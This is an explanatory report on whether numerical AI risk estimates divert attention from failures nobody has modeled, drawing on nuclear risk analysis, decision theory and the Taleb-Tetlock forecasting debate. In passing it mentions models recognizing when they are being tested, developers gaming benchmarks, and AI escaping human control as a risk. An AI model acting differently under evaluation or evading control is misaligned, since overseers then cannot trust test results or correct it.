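# Does quantified AI risk assessment draw attention away from failures nobody has modeled?

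## What the claim says and what would count as evidence for it

Quantified risk assessment means stating how likely or large a harm is, or a proxy for either, as a number or on a graded scale. Nuclear regulators have used it for reactors since the 1970s, and banks use it for their investments. AI developers, regulators and forecasters now apply it to the worst outcomes they can foresee from advanced AI, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping human control.

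Critics say that risk estimates create false confidence, so that an organization with a figure for the modeled dangers stops looking for unmodeled ones. Their usual precedent is value-at-risk, which banks relied on before the 2008 financial crisis. It estimates the loss that a portfolio has only a small, stated probability of exceeding over a stated period. The complaint combines two separate questions, whether the estimates omit important risks and whether producing them makes people look for those risks less. Estimates could easily omit important risks without making people look for them less.

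The question is pressing because governments have begun to ask for risk estimates that nobody yet knows how to produce well. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, points out that the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and the commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit all call for assessments of large-scale risk but mostly leave the method undefined. Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace can specify and bound the ways a system might fail, but this isn't possible for a general-purpose AI system working in open-ended settings. There is still pressure for more numbers. In its report card on AI companies, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the advocacy group Future of Life Institute urges Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones.

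### The measures in use

People who argue about "numbers" in AI risk often have different things in mind, and only some of them are probabilities of harm.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, and it usually yields a score. For example, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that in 2025 models finished hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from under 5% in late 2023. That figure is a success rate on a test, and to estimate the chance of harm from it, someone has to work out who would use the ability, against whom, and what defenses stand in the way. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) says that capability scores are inputs to a risk model, and that most published attempts at estimating AI risk produce only these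 inputs.

A capability threshold is a level of ability that a developer names in advance, committing to extra safeguards if a model reaches it. Test results and expert judgment are turned into a yes or no, without using a probability. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published safety policies in its overview *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). These policies set out how the companies will test for severe risks and respond to them. One common phrase is "meaningful uplift" in making a biological weapon, meaning extra help from the model. Jackson and colleagues think the phrase identifies the right danger but is too loose to enforce consistently.

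Graded ratings, such as "low" or "high", fall between quantified and unquantified assessment. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI accepts risk estimates as scores, matrices or probability distributions, and one acceptable entry would pair a probability of "unlikely" with an impact of "high". "Unlikely" is a coarse probability if a key defines it as a range of percentages. Without a key, one reader may take it to mean 1% and another 20%.

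To make a bottom-up estimate, an analyst lists pathways to harm and combines their probabilities into an overall probability or a loss figure. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray et al., 2025) sets out a six-step version. Analysts pick representative scenarios, then estimate how often each would begin, how likely it is to run to completion and how much damage it would do. Historical data supply a baseline, and experts use a model's test scores to judge how far AI shifts each step. A computer then runs many random trials to turn the experts' uncertainty into a range for annual damage. Barrett and colleagues (2025) applied the method to cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, and they hope that publishing specific numbers will let experts find exactly where they disagree.

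In a top-down estimate, the forecaster judges directly how probable an outcome is by any route, without listing the routes. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies and runs forecasting panels, asked experts about the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports their estimates as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Such an estimate can include routes that nobody has listed, but it doesn't show how much probability the forecaster assigned to them.

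Dashboards, which are regularly updated displays of a fixed set of indicators, can include any of these. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) displays probabilities of catastrophe that a group of AI models forecasts each week. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, also has a dashboard, described in its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. That dashboard's Risk Index summarizes how models perform on six tests for high-risk behavior. Only AIRO gives the probability of anything happening in the world, although someone glancing at the two dashboards could take both for measures of danger.

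### How engineers build an estimate from the bottom up

Most bottom-up work descends from probabilistic risk assessment, the method that nuclear engineers developed for estimating accidents too rare to count. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, gave it its standard definition. A risk is a set of triplets, each made up of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequence:

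R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), … , (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* explains how analysts fill in the list. They start with an initiating event, such as a broken cooling pipe, and draw an event tree that branches according to whether each safety system works. For each system, they draw a fault tree that traces that system's failure back to its possible causes. They then multiply the probabilities along each branch and add the results for branches that end in the same outcome.

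A small example with invented figures shows the mechanics. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, and two pumps can cool the core. The event tree has three branches. The main pump starts and the core is safe; the main pump fails, the backup starts and the core is safe; or both pumps fail and the core melts. A fault tree for the main pump might list a burnt-out motor, a stuck valve or a loss of power, and together these give it a 1 in 100 chance of failing. The backup would also fail 1 time in 100 on its own, but it shares the power supply, so when the main pump has failed the backup fails 1 time in 10. Core damage then has a frequency of

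1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1 in a million per year.

An analyst who overlooked the shared power supply would have calculated 1 in 10 million. The method is largely meant to catch that kind of dependency, and Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, considers this perhaps its most important advantage over assessment in words. Suppose that a flood that would destroy all cooling comes once in 100,000 years, and nobody put floods on the list. The true frequency is then 11 in a million, eleven times the calculated 1 in a million, even though the arithmetic was correct.

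### What a model can leave out

The flood is an unmodeled failure mode, a way of failing that the assessment in use does not represent. The term covers both failures nobody knows of and failures somebody knew about but left out. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) is the NRC's manual on such gaps, and its examples suggest dividing them into three kinds.

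Risk assessments omit some known failures. A plant's owner may never have commissioned an earthquake analysis, or may have decided that fires set off by earthquakes add too little risk to justify analyzing them. AI risk models omit many known failures. Jackson and colleagues say that any modeling effort has to pick a narrow subset of scenarios. They also say that most current risk models assume the steps of an attack are independent, even though an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably good at evading detection too.

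Other failures are known but cannot currently be quantified. Drouin and colleagues mention ageing equipment and organizational factors, which analysts have no agreed way to model. In the extreme case, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, people can name the outcomes but have no sound basis for assigning them probabilities. An AI system escaping its developers' control is arguably such a case, because there are no comparable past events to count.

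The remaining failures are ones that nobody has imagined. Decision theorists call this unawareness. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) say they think it is the central difficulty with advanced AI, because analysts cannot list the events whose probabilities they want to estimate. They sort possible catastrophes into observed, imagined but not yet observed, and unimagined, and they want institutions whose job is to keep moving events out of the unimagined group.

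An analyst can add a known but omitted failure to the model, or calculate a worst case for it and show that it hardly matters. Drouin and colleagues concede that no analysis can deal with failures nobody has imagined. For those, the NRC relies instead on safety margins, several independent layers of protection and monitoring of how plants perform.

### The claim in four steps

For the critics to be right about AI, four things have to hold:

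1. The number omits a substantial part of the real risk.
2. The people who read it do not allow for the omission.
3. Attention, staff or influence then moves away from what the number omits.
4. Decisions get worse as a result.

The claim that quantified assessments omit unmodeled failures has the widest support. Jackson and colleagues report that many current methods may give a lower bound on risk, since they add up only the scenarios that somebody chose to model. A lower bound is misleading if a company or regulator takes it for the total, but there is less evidence that this happens. The workshop's participants feared that very detailed models give a "false sense of accuracy", and Touzet and colleagues, who favor quantification, warn that people tend to give numbers too much weight, especially precise-looking ones. These worries are reasonable, but they aren't measurements of how readers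 of AI risk figures behave.

In this report, "crowding out" means a fall in the attention, staff or influence given to unmodeled failures that is caused by quantifying other risks. A fall with another cause does not count. Nobody attends to a failure that nobody has imagined, but an organization can cut back the work that might have revealed it, such as open-ended testing, reports of near misses and scenario analysis. Scenario analysis means describing specific ways events could go wrong and working out the consequences, with or without probabilities. A bank's stress test, which calculates losses under a specified bad scenario, is one form of it. All of this work leaves traces in budgets and job descriptions, so an outsider could in principle count it.

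One step can also happen without the others. A safety team may know that its tests miss some failures and still spend the year on testing because managers judge it by test scores, so testing crowds out other work even though nobody is misled. A company may misread a reassuring figure and release a model it should have held back, without having moved anyone off scenario work. And a shift of attention need not be a mistake if the neglected dangers were small and the measured ones large.

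### Other explanations

Advocates of quantification expect it to encourage the search for unmodeled failures. Paté-Cornell's first instruction to the analyst is to generate a set of failure scenarios as complete as knowledge allows, so on her account analysts must imagine failures before they can produce a number. Touzet and colleagues say that analysts need scenarios to get an overall picture of the risk, and estimates to help people choose between precautions. Jackson and colleagues add that building a model exposes hidden assumptions and missing evidence even before anyone enters a figure. Many of these advocates build risk models themselves, and they are describing good practice. Jackson and colleagues say that in current practice, scenario work and estimation often go on separately, and analysts quantify what they have data for. Where that happens, the benefit the advocates expect may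 never arrive.

Organizations that neglect scenarios may have neglected them even without quantified risk assessment. Paté-Cornell recalls that before the 2010 BP accident in the Gulf of Mexico, the crew had seen several near misses and hoped that the disaster would not happen on their watch. They could do that without a probability model. She also remarks that people who have ignored a rare failure tend to explain afterwards that it was too unlikely to consider. If that is the usual pattern, people use the probability to excuse the neglect afterwards, and abolishing quantification would not prevent the neglect.

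Alternatively, the numbers may be manipulated without deceiving anyone. Workshop participants worried about developers gaming benchmarks and under-reporting failures, and about models recognizing when they are being tested. If everyone concerned discounts the published figures and makes the real decisions on commercial grounds, the figures create no false confidence. Printing warnings about unmodeled risk beside them would not help in that case, though outside auditors might make a considerable difference.

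### What evidence could settle it

Theory can show that a model of an open-ended system must omit something, and under what conditions a careful reader could correct for the omission. We need empirical evidence to know how much models omit in practice and whether readers do correct for it.

The best evidence for omission is a track record. Where accidents are common enough, or a program runs long enough, an analyst can compare the predicted accident rate with the observed one. Catastrophes caused by AI have no such record. Jackson and colleagues call this a basic problem for the field, because nobody can validate a model against events that it exists to prevent. A more modest check is to look at what AI models did after release that their developers had not tested for.

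Experiments can test whether people misread a risk assessment by overlooking what it leaves out. A researcher can randomly assign some people to see an incomplete list of causes, or a figure in place of a description, and check whether they allow for what is missing. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups can be attributed to what they were shown. However, volunteers answering questions for an hour may not reason like a bank's risk committee, and they have no staff to reassign, so these experiments can't show whether an organization would move staff away from unmodeled failures.

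It is much harder to show that quantification crowds out scenario work. Inquiries after a disaster often find that the organization had plenty of numbers and had ignored the scenario that ruined it. That finding fits the critics' account, but it fits equally well if the organization would have ignored the scenario anyway. Telling the two apart requires comparing how much scenario work organizations do with and without quantification, ideally in similar organizations of which only some were required to quantify their risks. Counting scenario work before and after quantification gives weaker evidence, because budgets, managers and the danger itself also change in the meantime.

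Judging whether decisions got worse requires something to compare them with. Opponents of a government reactor study raised an early form of the critics' complaint when they said they feared the accidents its analysts "haven't thought of". Kaplan and Garrick agreed that the study was incomplete but denied that this counted against building reactors, since an analysis of any alternative would be incomplete in the same way. The same reasoning applies to methods of assessment. A risk figure that omits half the danger may still lead to better choices than a one-word rating that omits just as much, or than no assessment at all.

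In AI, it is hard to find a comparison group. Twelve companies have committed to testing for severe risks, so few leading developers measure nothing. The practice is also recent, and there is little record from before it began. Finance and nuclear power have decades of evidence for both kinds of comparison.

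## Theoretical arguments about uncertainty and risks outside a model

Economists and philosophers have argued for a century about whether every danger has a probability. Critics of quantified risk assessment often appeal to the economist Frank Knight, who separated measurable risks from unmeasurable uncertainties. Knight's text supports these critics less than they suppose, and less than later writers do.

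### Uncertainty that nobody can measure

Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, wanted to explain why competition does not eliminate profits. He wrote that some probabilities follow from reasoning alone, like the chance of rolling a six, and others come from counting, as when an insurer tabulates how many buildings burn down each year. A business that faces only dangers like these can pool its losses with other people's and treat them as a regular cost. A manufacturer considering whether to enlarge his factory can't do that, because no other case is similar enough to his to be worth counting, so he has to rely on an estimate. Knight used "risk" for what people can measure and "uncertainty" for what they can't, and he thought that profit came from uncertainty.

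Knight described people routinely putting probabilities on uncertain events. In his example, a manufacturer considering whether to extend his factory estimates how the extension will turn out, then estimates how far to trust his own judgment, and may express that confidence as a fraction. Knight thought it "fatally misleading" to call the fraction an objective probability. But he also wrote that when somebody faces a single case on its own, there is "no difference for conduct" between a measurable risk and an unmeasurable uncertainty, because either way the person acts on the odds they believe in.

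LeRoy and Singell (1987) argue in *Knight on Risk and Uncertainty* that economists have misread Knight. They say he assumed that people always act as if they had subjective probabilities, meaning personal degrees of belief. By "uncertainty" he meant, in their reading, situations in which insurance markets collapse, either because insured people stop taking care or because the worst risks buy most of the cover. They seem to be right about subjective probabilities, but the insurance claim is harder to find in the chapters where Knight defines his terms. The reason he gives there for uncertainty is that the situation is too nearly unique to group with others. Either way, Knight is a poor authority for the view that nobody should ever state a probability for an unprecedented event. He does support a narrower objection to presenting a judgment about such an event as a measurement.

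John Maynard Keynes went further in *A Treatise on Probability*, which also came out in 1921. He held that a probability is a logical relation between a conclusion and the evidence for it, and that this relation often has no numerical value. Sometimes a person can say only that one conclusion is more likely than another, and sometimes not even that. His example was someone judging whether it will rain when the barometer is high but the clouds are black. Keynes saw no reason why there had to be a correct way to balance the two signs. He also distinguished the probability of a conclusion from the weight of the evidence, which is roughly how much evidence there is. More evidence can leave a probability at one half and still make it much safer to rely on.

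*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes choices in which the amount of evidence makes a visible difference, and reasonable people refuse to act as though they had probabilities at all. In the best-known example, an urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mix. A player can win $100 by betting on the color of the ball drawn. The player chooses first between red and black, then between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow".

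| Bet | Chance of winning | Value to someone half-confident in an even mix |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | $33 |
| Black | between 0 and 2/3 | $17 |
| Red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 | $50 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | $67 |

Most people Ellsberg asked chose red over black, and then chose "black or yellow" over "red or yellow". No set of probabilities fits both choices. If r, b and y are the probabilities of the three colors, the first choice implies that r is greater than b. The second implies that b + y is greater than r + y, and therefore that b is greater than r.

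Some of the leading economists and statisticians of the time made these choices, and several stuck to them after Ellsberg pointed out the conflict. He thought they were following a sensible rule, which the last column of the table applies. Players work out what a bet is worth on their best estimate of the mix, here equal numbers of black and yellow, and what it is worth on the worst possible mix. They then average the two values, giving more weight to the first the more they trust the estimate. For someone who half trusts it, black is worth half of $33 plus half of $0, or $16.50.

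A bare probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. In the urn example, a table of risk estimates would list red and black at 33% each, the best estimate for both, even though one figure comes from counting balls and the other is a guess made without knowing how many balls are that color.

### The reply that choices reveal probabilities

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti and the American statistician Leonard Savage developed a theory that leaves no room for Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. They held that the odds at which a person would bet for or against an event reveal that person's probability for it. *De Finetti on Uncertainty* explains that risk and uncertainty then become indistinguishable, because any event can be given a number in this way.

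The theory also gives people a reason to keep their numbers consistent. Suppose someone sets a price of $40 on each of two tickets, one that pays $100 if it rains tomorrow and one that pays $100 if it stays dry, and will buy or sell either at that price. A bookmaker buys both for $80. One of them must pay out, so the seller loses $20 whatever the weather. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and the seller can avoid it only by setting prices that add up to $100, just as the probabilities of rain and no rain add up to one.

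Savage proved, without using a bookmaker, that anyone whose preferences obey seven postulates behaves as if maximizing expected utility (the average value of the outcomes, weighted by probability) with a single set of probabilities. Ellsberg's players break the postulate central to what Savage called the sure-thing principle. Under that postulate, if two bets pay the same amount in some case, the size of that amount shouldn't affect the choice between them. Red and black both pay nothing on yellow, and "red or yellow" and "black or yellow" both pay $100 on yellow. Someone who prefers red to black should therefore prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow".

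The decision theorist Howard Raiffa used a coin toss to argue against Ellsberg's pattern of choices. In his first package of bets, heads gives you the bet on red and tails gives you the bet on "black or yellow". Exactly one of those bets wins whichever ball is drawn, so you have a 50% chance of $100. In the second package, heads gives you black and tails gives you "red or yellow", and your chance is 50% for the same reason. People with the popular preferences like the first package's bet better on both heads and tails, yet the two packages offer the same chance of the same prize. Ellsberg answered that adding the coin had changed the problem. He was partly right, since a regulator deciding once about one technology has no coin to toss, but Raiffa's example does make the popular choices look less reasonable.

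The Dutch book argument has a larger gap, because it works only against people who will take either side of a bet at the same price. A bookmaker can't guarantee a loss for someone who will buy the rain ticket for up to $40, sell it for $60 or more, and refuse to trade in between. This person's probability of rain is a range from 40% to 60%, and Ellsberg defended such ranges in his doctoral thesis.

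John Kay, an economist, and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, reject the betting argument altogether in their book *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). SUERF's *radical uncertainty*, a policy note from a European association of economists and bankers, gives their answer as "rational people do not bet on most things". A pandemic was widely expected, but on their view it makes no sense to ask for the probability that one would start in Wuhan in December 2019. A private person can decline most bets, but a government can't always, because allowing a dangerous technology and forbidding it are both gambles. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on AI risk, concludes that decision makers in that position have no alternative to rough and contested probabilities from experts.

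Savage violated his own assumptions when Ellsberg presented him with the urn problems. He later admitted in a letter that the assumptions might be unsatisfactory, but said he didn't know how to build a mathematical theory on more realistic ones. Even if they are right, they guarantee very little about the quality of a forecast. A person who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 90% and the chance of no catastrophe at 10% is coherent, and so is one who puts them at 1% and 99%. Coherence protects both from accepting a set of bets that is certain to lose money, but it gives no reason to believe either forecast.

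### Possibilities that nobody has thought of

In Ellsberg's game, a case of Knightian uncertainty, every player knows that the ball will be red, black or yellow. A player facing unawareness might draw a green ball without having considered that there could be one. Savage's theory doesn't cover unawareness, because it starts from a complete list of the ways the world might turn out.

"For completeness," Knight added a last type of uncertainty, which covers events so revolutionary and unexpected that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgment, but he did not pursue it. Carpenter and colleagues call this condition "radical uncertainty", a phrase they borrow from Kay and King, and argue that AI analysts would still face it even if they solved Knight's problem.

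In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a theory of how a reasonable person's probabilities should change when they learn of a new possibility. Under this theory, which they call reverse Bayesianism, the old possibilities become less likely, but the ratios between their probabilities stay the same. For example, an investigator might think there is an 80% chance that a mechanical fault caused an accident and a 20% chance that human error did. If a colleague suggests sabotage and the investigator gives it 10%, the other two probabilities fall to 72% and 18%, which keeps their ratio at four to one.

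In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), the philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue that noticing a new possibility can change the relative probabilities of the old ones. If thinking about sabotage reminds the investigator how unhappy the staff were, carelessness may start to look more likely relative to a broken part. The analyst then has to reconsider the whole estimate, instead of just setting aside some probability for the new danger.

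Both theories describe what to do after the discovery. Before it, an analyst can only reserve some probability for "something else", though past experience can guide how much. If three of the last ten accidents an investigator studied had causes that nobody had listed, the investigator has good reason to reserve more than 1%. It is much harder to estimate the size of the loss or work out which precautions would help, because both depend on what the "something else" turns out to be.

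### The argument against numbers, step by step

Put together, these ideas give critics of quantified AI risk assessment an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. AI catastrophes have no frequency record, and nobody can list all the forms they might take.
2. So no probability of an AI catastrophe is justified.
3. So stating one misleads people.
4. So scenarios, or decision rules that need no probabilities, should replace it.

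There is no frequency record, but the claim about listing needs more care. Carpenter and colleagues compare AI with new medicines. A drug may harm the liver, but doctors already know what liver damage looks like and how to test for it, so the open question is how often it will happen. They add that medicine took more than a century to develop the vocabulary and reporting systems needed to count such harms. AI has nothing comparable yet, which is a serious problem for bottom-up estimates.

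A top-down estimate is less exposed to this objection because its two outcomes cover every possibility. For example, AI either kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 or it doesn't. But because the forecaster leaves out how the deaths would come about, other people have few intermediate steps to check.

The conclusion that no probability is justified depends on what counts as justification. If only a frequency record counts, then businesses and governments make most of their important decisions on unjustified probabilities. *Big Bang, Low Bar* cites the case of the engineers who raised concerns about the space shuttle *Challenger* before it was lost in 1986. They had no large statistical trials to draw on either, and few people now think that NASA was right to disregard them. Keynes suggests a more defensible version of the argument. The evidence on AI may give someone good grounds for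 thinking that a catastrophe is likelier than one in a million and less likely than not, but no grounds for choosing between 1% and 3%. A critic can then object to the precise figure without objecting to the range.

These arguments don't establish that stating a probability misleads people. Ellsberg's urn shows how a figure could mislead, because 33% looks the same whether it comes from a count or a guess. But the forecaster could give a range or explain what the figure is based on. Experiments are needed to find out whether readers would take that information into account.

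For the last step, critics can cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations. According to Carpenter and colleagues, Sunstein (2023) argues that regulators must treat Knightian uncertainty as a persistent part of their work that more research won't remove. In that paper, *Knightian Uncertainty*, he disputes the common view among economists that such uncertainty isn't real, and he mentions AI as a field where it may arise. The obvious rule for a regulator without probabilities is maximin, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein sees its appeal but warns that eliminating the worst case can be very expensive, sacrifice great benefits and create new uncertain dangers.

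Suppose a regulator has to decide whether to permit an AI model that is very good at designing drugs. The worst case of permitting it is that somebody uses it to design a pathogen, and the worst case of banning it is that a natural pandemic arrives and nobody has the drug the model would have found. Each could kill many millions, so maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, gives no useful answer. Most people would want to know which of the two is more plausible, which means weighing them by likelihood. Unawareness is a further problem for maximin, because a regulator can compare only the worst cases that somebody has thought of.

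Scenario writers face the same difficulty. They can imagine thousands of disasters but have time to develop perhaps ten. If they choose the ten partly because those seem more plausible than the rest, they are grading likelihoods, which already counts as quantified risk assessment.

Scenario writers can work with much less than a precise probability, though. Some precautions are cheap and help in nearly every scenario, so an organization can adopt them without deciding which scenario is most likely. Offline backups, for example, help against most kinds of cyberattack. The organization needs finer judgments of likelihood when precautions are expensive or when guarding against one danger increases another. The argument therefore gives good reason to distrust precise figures and to keep writing scenarios, but it doesn't show that scenarios can replace quantified assessment entirely.

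### The chance that the estimate is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that when a report puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure assumes the report's own argument is sound. The chance that the people who wrote it made a mistake is surely greater than one in a billion.

Basic probability theory gives a way to allow for this. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A mean that the argument behind the estimate is sound. If the catastrophe happens, the argument was either sound or not, so the two cases add up to the whole:

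P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. With a vertical bar for "given", that turns the equation into

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Take an estimate of 1 in a million, and suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed. Suppose also that if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is 1 in 100. Then

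P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

which is about 11 in a million. Roughly ten of the eleven come from the possibility of a mistake. Ord and colleagues use smaller figures in their own example, where an estimate of one in a billion rises to about one in a million.

Ord and colleagues think even a careful analysis often has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals. Hospital staff get the dose wrong for about 1% to 2% of the drugs they give, despite trying hard to get it right.

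Mistakes can enter through the calculation, the model or the theory. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model neglected the contribution of one form of lithium, and the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because his theory left out radioactive heating, which nobody yet knew about. The lithium reaction in Castle Bravo is a clear example of an unmodeled failure mode, and Kelvin's mistake came close to pure unawareness.

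Ord and colleagues applied their formula to particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. One influential analysis put the chance that a collider on Long Island would produce a dangerous form of matter at less than 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument had a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is far higher than the estimate itself. The physicists had in fact made an error by treating the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would have been around to observe anything else. The collider had run for five years before two other researchers noticed. Their corrected estimate was below 1 in a trillion per year, so finding a flaw doesn't always mean the danger was greater than estimated.

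One objection to this approach is that if an argument is unsound, the true probability might be lower than the estimate as well as higher. Ord and colleagues agree in general, but when the estimate is close to zero, almost any other value is higher, so doubt about the argument pushes the total up. For larger estimates the correction hardly matters. A forecast of 2% with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw rises only to about 2.05%, even if a flaw would mean a 50% chance of disaster. The formula therefore matters mainly for reassuring estimates. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes the same point about the Large Hadron Collider, after a physicist spoke of a chance of disaster below 1 in 10⁴⁰. The chance of a mistake is so much larger than this figure that the figure is almost no guide to how safe the machine is.

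A more serious weakness is that nobody knows what values to put into the second half of the formula. Ord and colleagues say so about the chance of disaster if the collider's safety argument fails. The total is very sensitive to these guesses. If the chance of a flaw in the worked example is 1 in 10, which seems more realistic for a model of AI catastrophe, the total rises from 11 in a million to about 1,000 in a million, and almost none of it comes from the original analysis.

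Even so, the formula can be used to challenge false confidence. The total probability of X can never be smaller than P(X|not A) multiplied by P(not A). Suppose a developer claims that its model has a 1 in a million chance of causing a catastrophe, and admits to a 1 in 100 chance that its analysis is flawed. It then has to explain why the chance of catastrophe would be no more than 1 in 10,000 if the analysis were flawed. Ord and colleagues made a similar demand of the operators of the Large Hadron Collider. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, and the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, then the chance of disaster if it was wrong would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no substantive argument for a figure that low. Without numbers, a critic could only have said that the physicists might be mistaken.

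Analysts can also respond with a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. The safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider gave three arguments in sequence, with the second and third as backups in case the earlier ones failed. An AI developer could, for example, show that a model lacks a dangerous ability and that the safeguards would hold even if the model had it. A second argument helps less if the same mistake could undermine both.

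### What a yes-or-no forecast leaves out

An analyst could get the probability of a disaster exactly right and still badly underestimate the harm. This is the central complaint of Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who has argued for years with the psychologist Philip Tetlock about what forecasts are good for. Tetlock ran forecasting tournaments that identified unusually accurate amateurs, whom he calls superforecasters. Taleb and Tetlock co-wrote *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013) and have since disagreed in print about what it said.

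Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, illustrates the complaint with a trader who tells his boss that the market will probably rise, but whose boss then discovers that he has bet on a fall. The forecast and the bet are consistent. In an invented example, a market with a 90% chance of rising by 1% and a 10% chance of falling by 20% will probably rise, but on average it loses 1.1%.

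The gap between probability and average loss becomes very large under fat tails, which means that rare extreme events account for much of the total harm. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, write it as a formula. Let X be the size of the loss and K the threshold in a yes-or-no question, such as "Will a pandemic kill more than a million people?" The expected loss from events above the threshold is

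K × P(X > K) + ∫ P(X > x) dx, with the integral running from K to infinity.

The first part counts every event above the threshold as if its harm only just reached the threshold. The integral adds the harm beyond that point, and a yes-or-no forecast contains no information about it. If everyone agrees on a 1% chance of a pandemic that kills more than a million people, the first part comes to 10,000 expected deaths. In the standard fat-tailed distribution, the Pareto, the total is the first part multiplied by α/(α − 1), where a smaller α means a fatter tail. The total is 15,000 deaths if α is 3 and 110,000 if α is 1.1. Two forecasters could therefore give the same probability and score equally well in a tournament, but disagree sevenfold about how much harm to expect.

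The problem is even worse for some dangers. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) report that α appears to be below 1 for pandemic deaths, so the formula gives no finite average. The world's population limits the number of deaths, so the actual average is finite, but it depends on extremes so rare that past pandemics reveal very little about it. Taleb and his colleagues recommend studying the shape of the tail and taking early precautions when harm can multiply through a whole system. They call the use of forecasting tournaments to assess such risks a "masquerade".

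In *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied that the tournaments were never meant for that. American intelligence agencies had sponsored them to improve analysts' forecasts on questions whose answers would soon be known, and the organizers chose questions about outcomes that experts considered 10% to 90% likely. On more than 400 questions over four years, the winning program's error scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its rivals, which included a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

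Tetlock and colleagues call the choice between better probabilities and awareness of systemic risk a false dichotomy, because anyone who raises alarms must also decide which alarms to ignore. Taleb and colleagues had conceded that some claims are "frivolous risk claims". Tetlock and colleagues ask how improbable a story must be to count as frivolous, and they think any answer relies on an unstated probability. Without some way of sorting the claims, anyone with a frightening enough story could veto any technology. More accurate forecasters can sort them with fewer false alarms. In an illustration loosely based on tournament results, superforecasters who catch half of the real threats raise false alarms in 16% of the harmless cases, compared with 31% for ordinary forecasters.

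In their 2023 reply, Taleb and colleagues deny that the two approaches complement each other. The probability of passing a threshold can fall while the expected loss beyond it rises, if extreme events become rarer but much larger. They also doubt that better probabilities would change many decisions, and ask what a commander would do differently on learning that the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea was 17% rather than 15%. Tetlock and colleagues had used an example more favorable to better probabilities, in which a president learns in the fall of 2019 that the chance of a pandemic the next year has risen from 1% to 10%.

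Taleb's side is right that a probability alone doesn't measure harm, but this matters more for some AI forecasts than for others. When forecasters give the probability that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity, the worst possible death toll is only ten times that threshold, although the loss is much larger if extinction also counts as the loss of all future generations. The omission matters a great deal when the question is whether an AI-enabled cyberattack will cause at least a billion dollars of damage, because the damage could be a thousand times that. Forecasting the size of the loss as well would address the problem in both cases, and Tetlock and colleagues accept that tail risks call for forecasts of the whole range of outcomes.

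Taleb's method is also quantitative, and it needs data. Statisticians can estimate the tail for pandemics and wars from hundreds of historical cases, but they can't do the same for AI catastrophes. That leaves only Taleb's rule of precaution, which raises Tetlock's question about where to stop. Tetlock and his colleagues have no proven method for such events either. They expect the benefit of their training to fall toward zero as events become rarer, and they admit that nobody knows how quickly.

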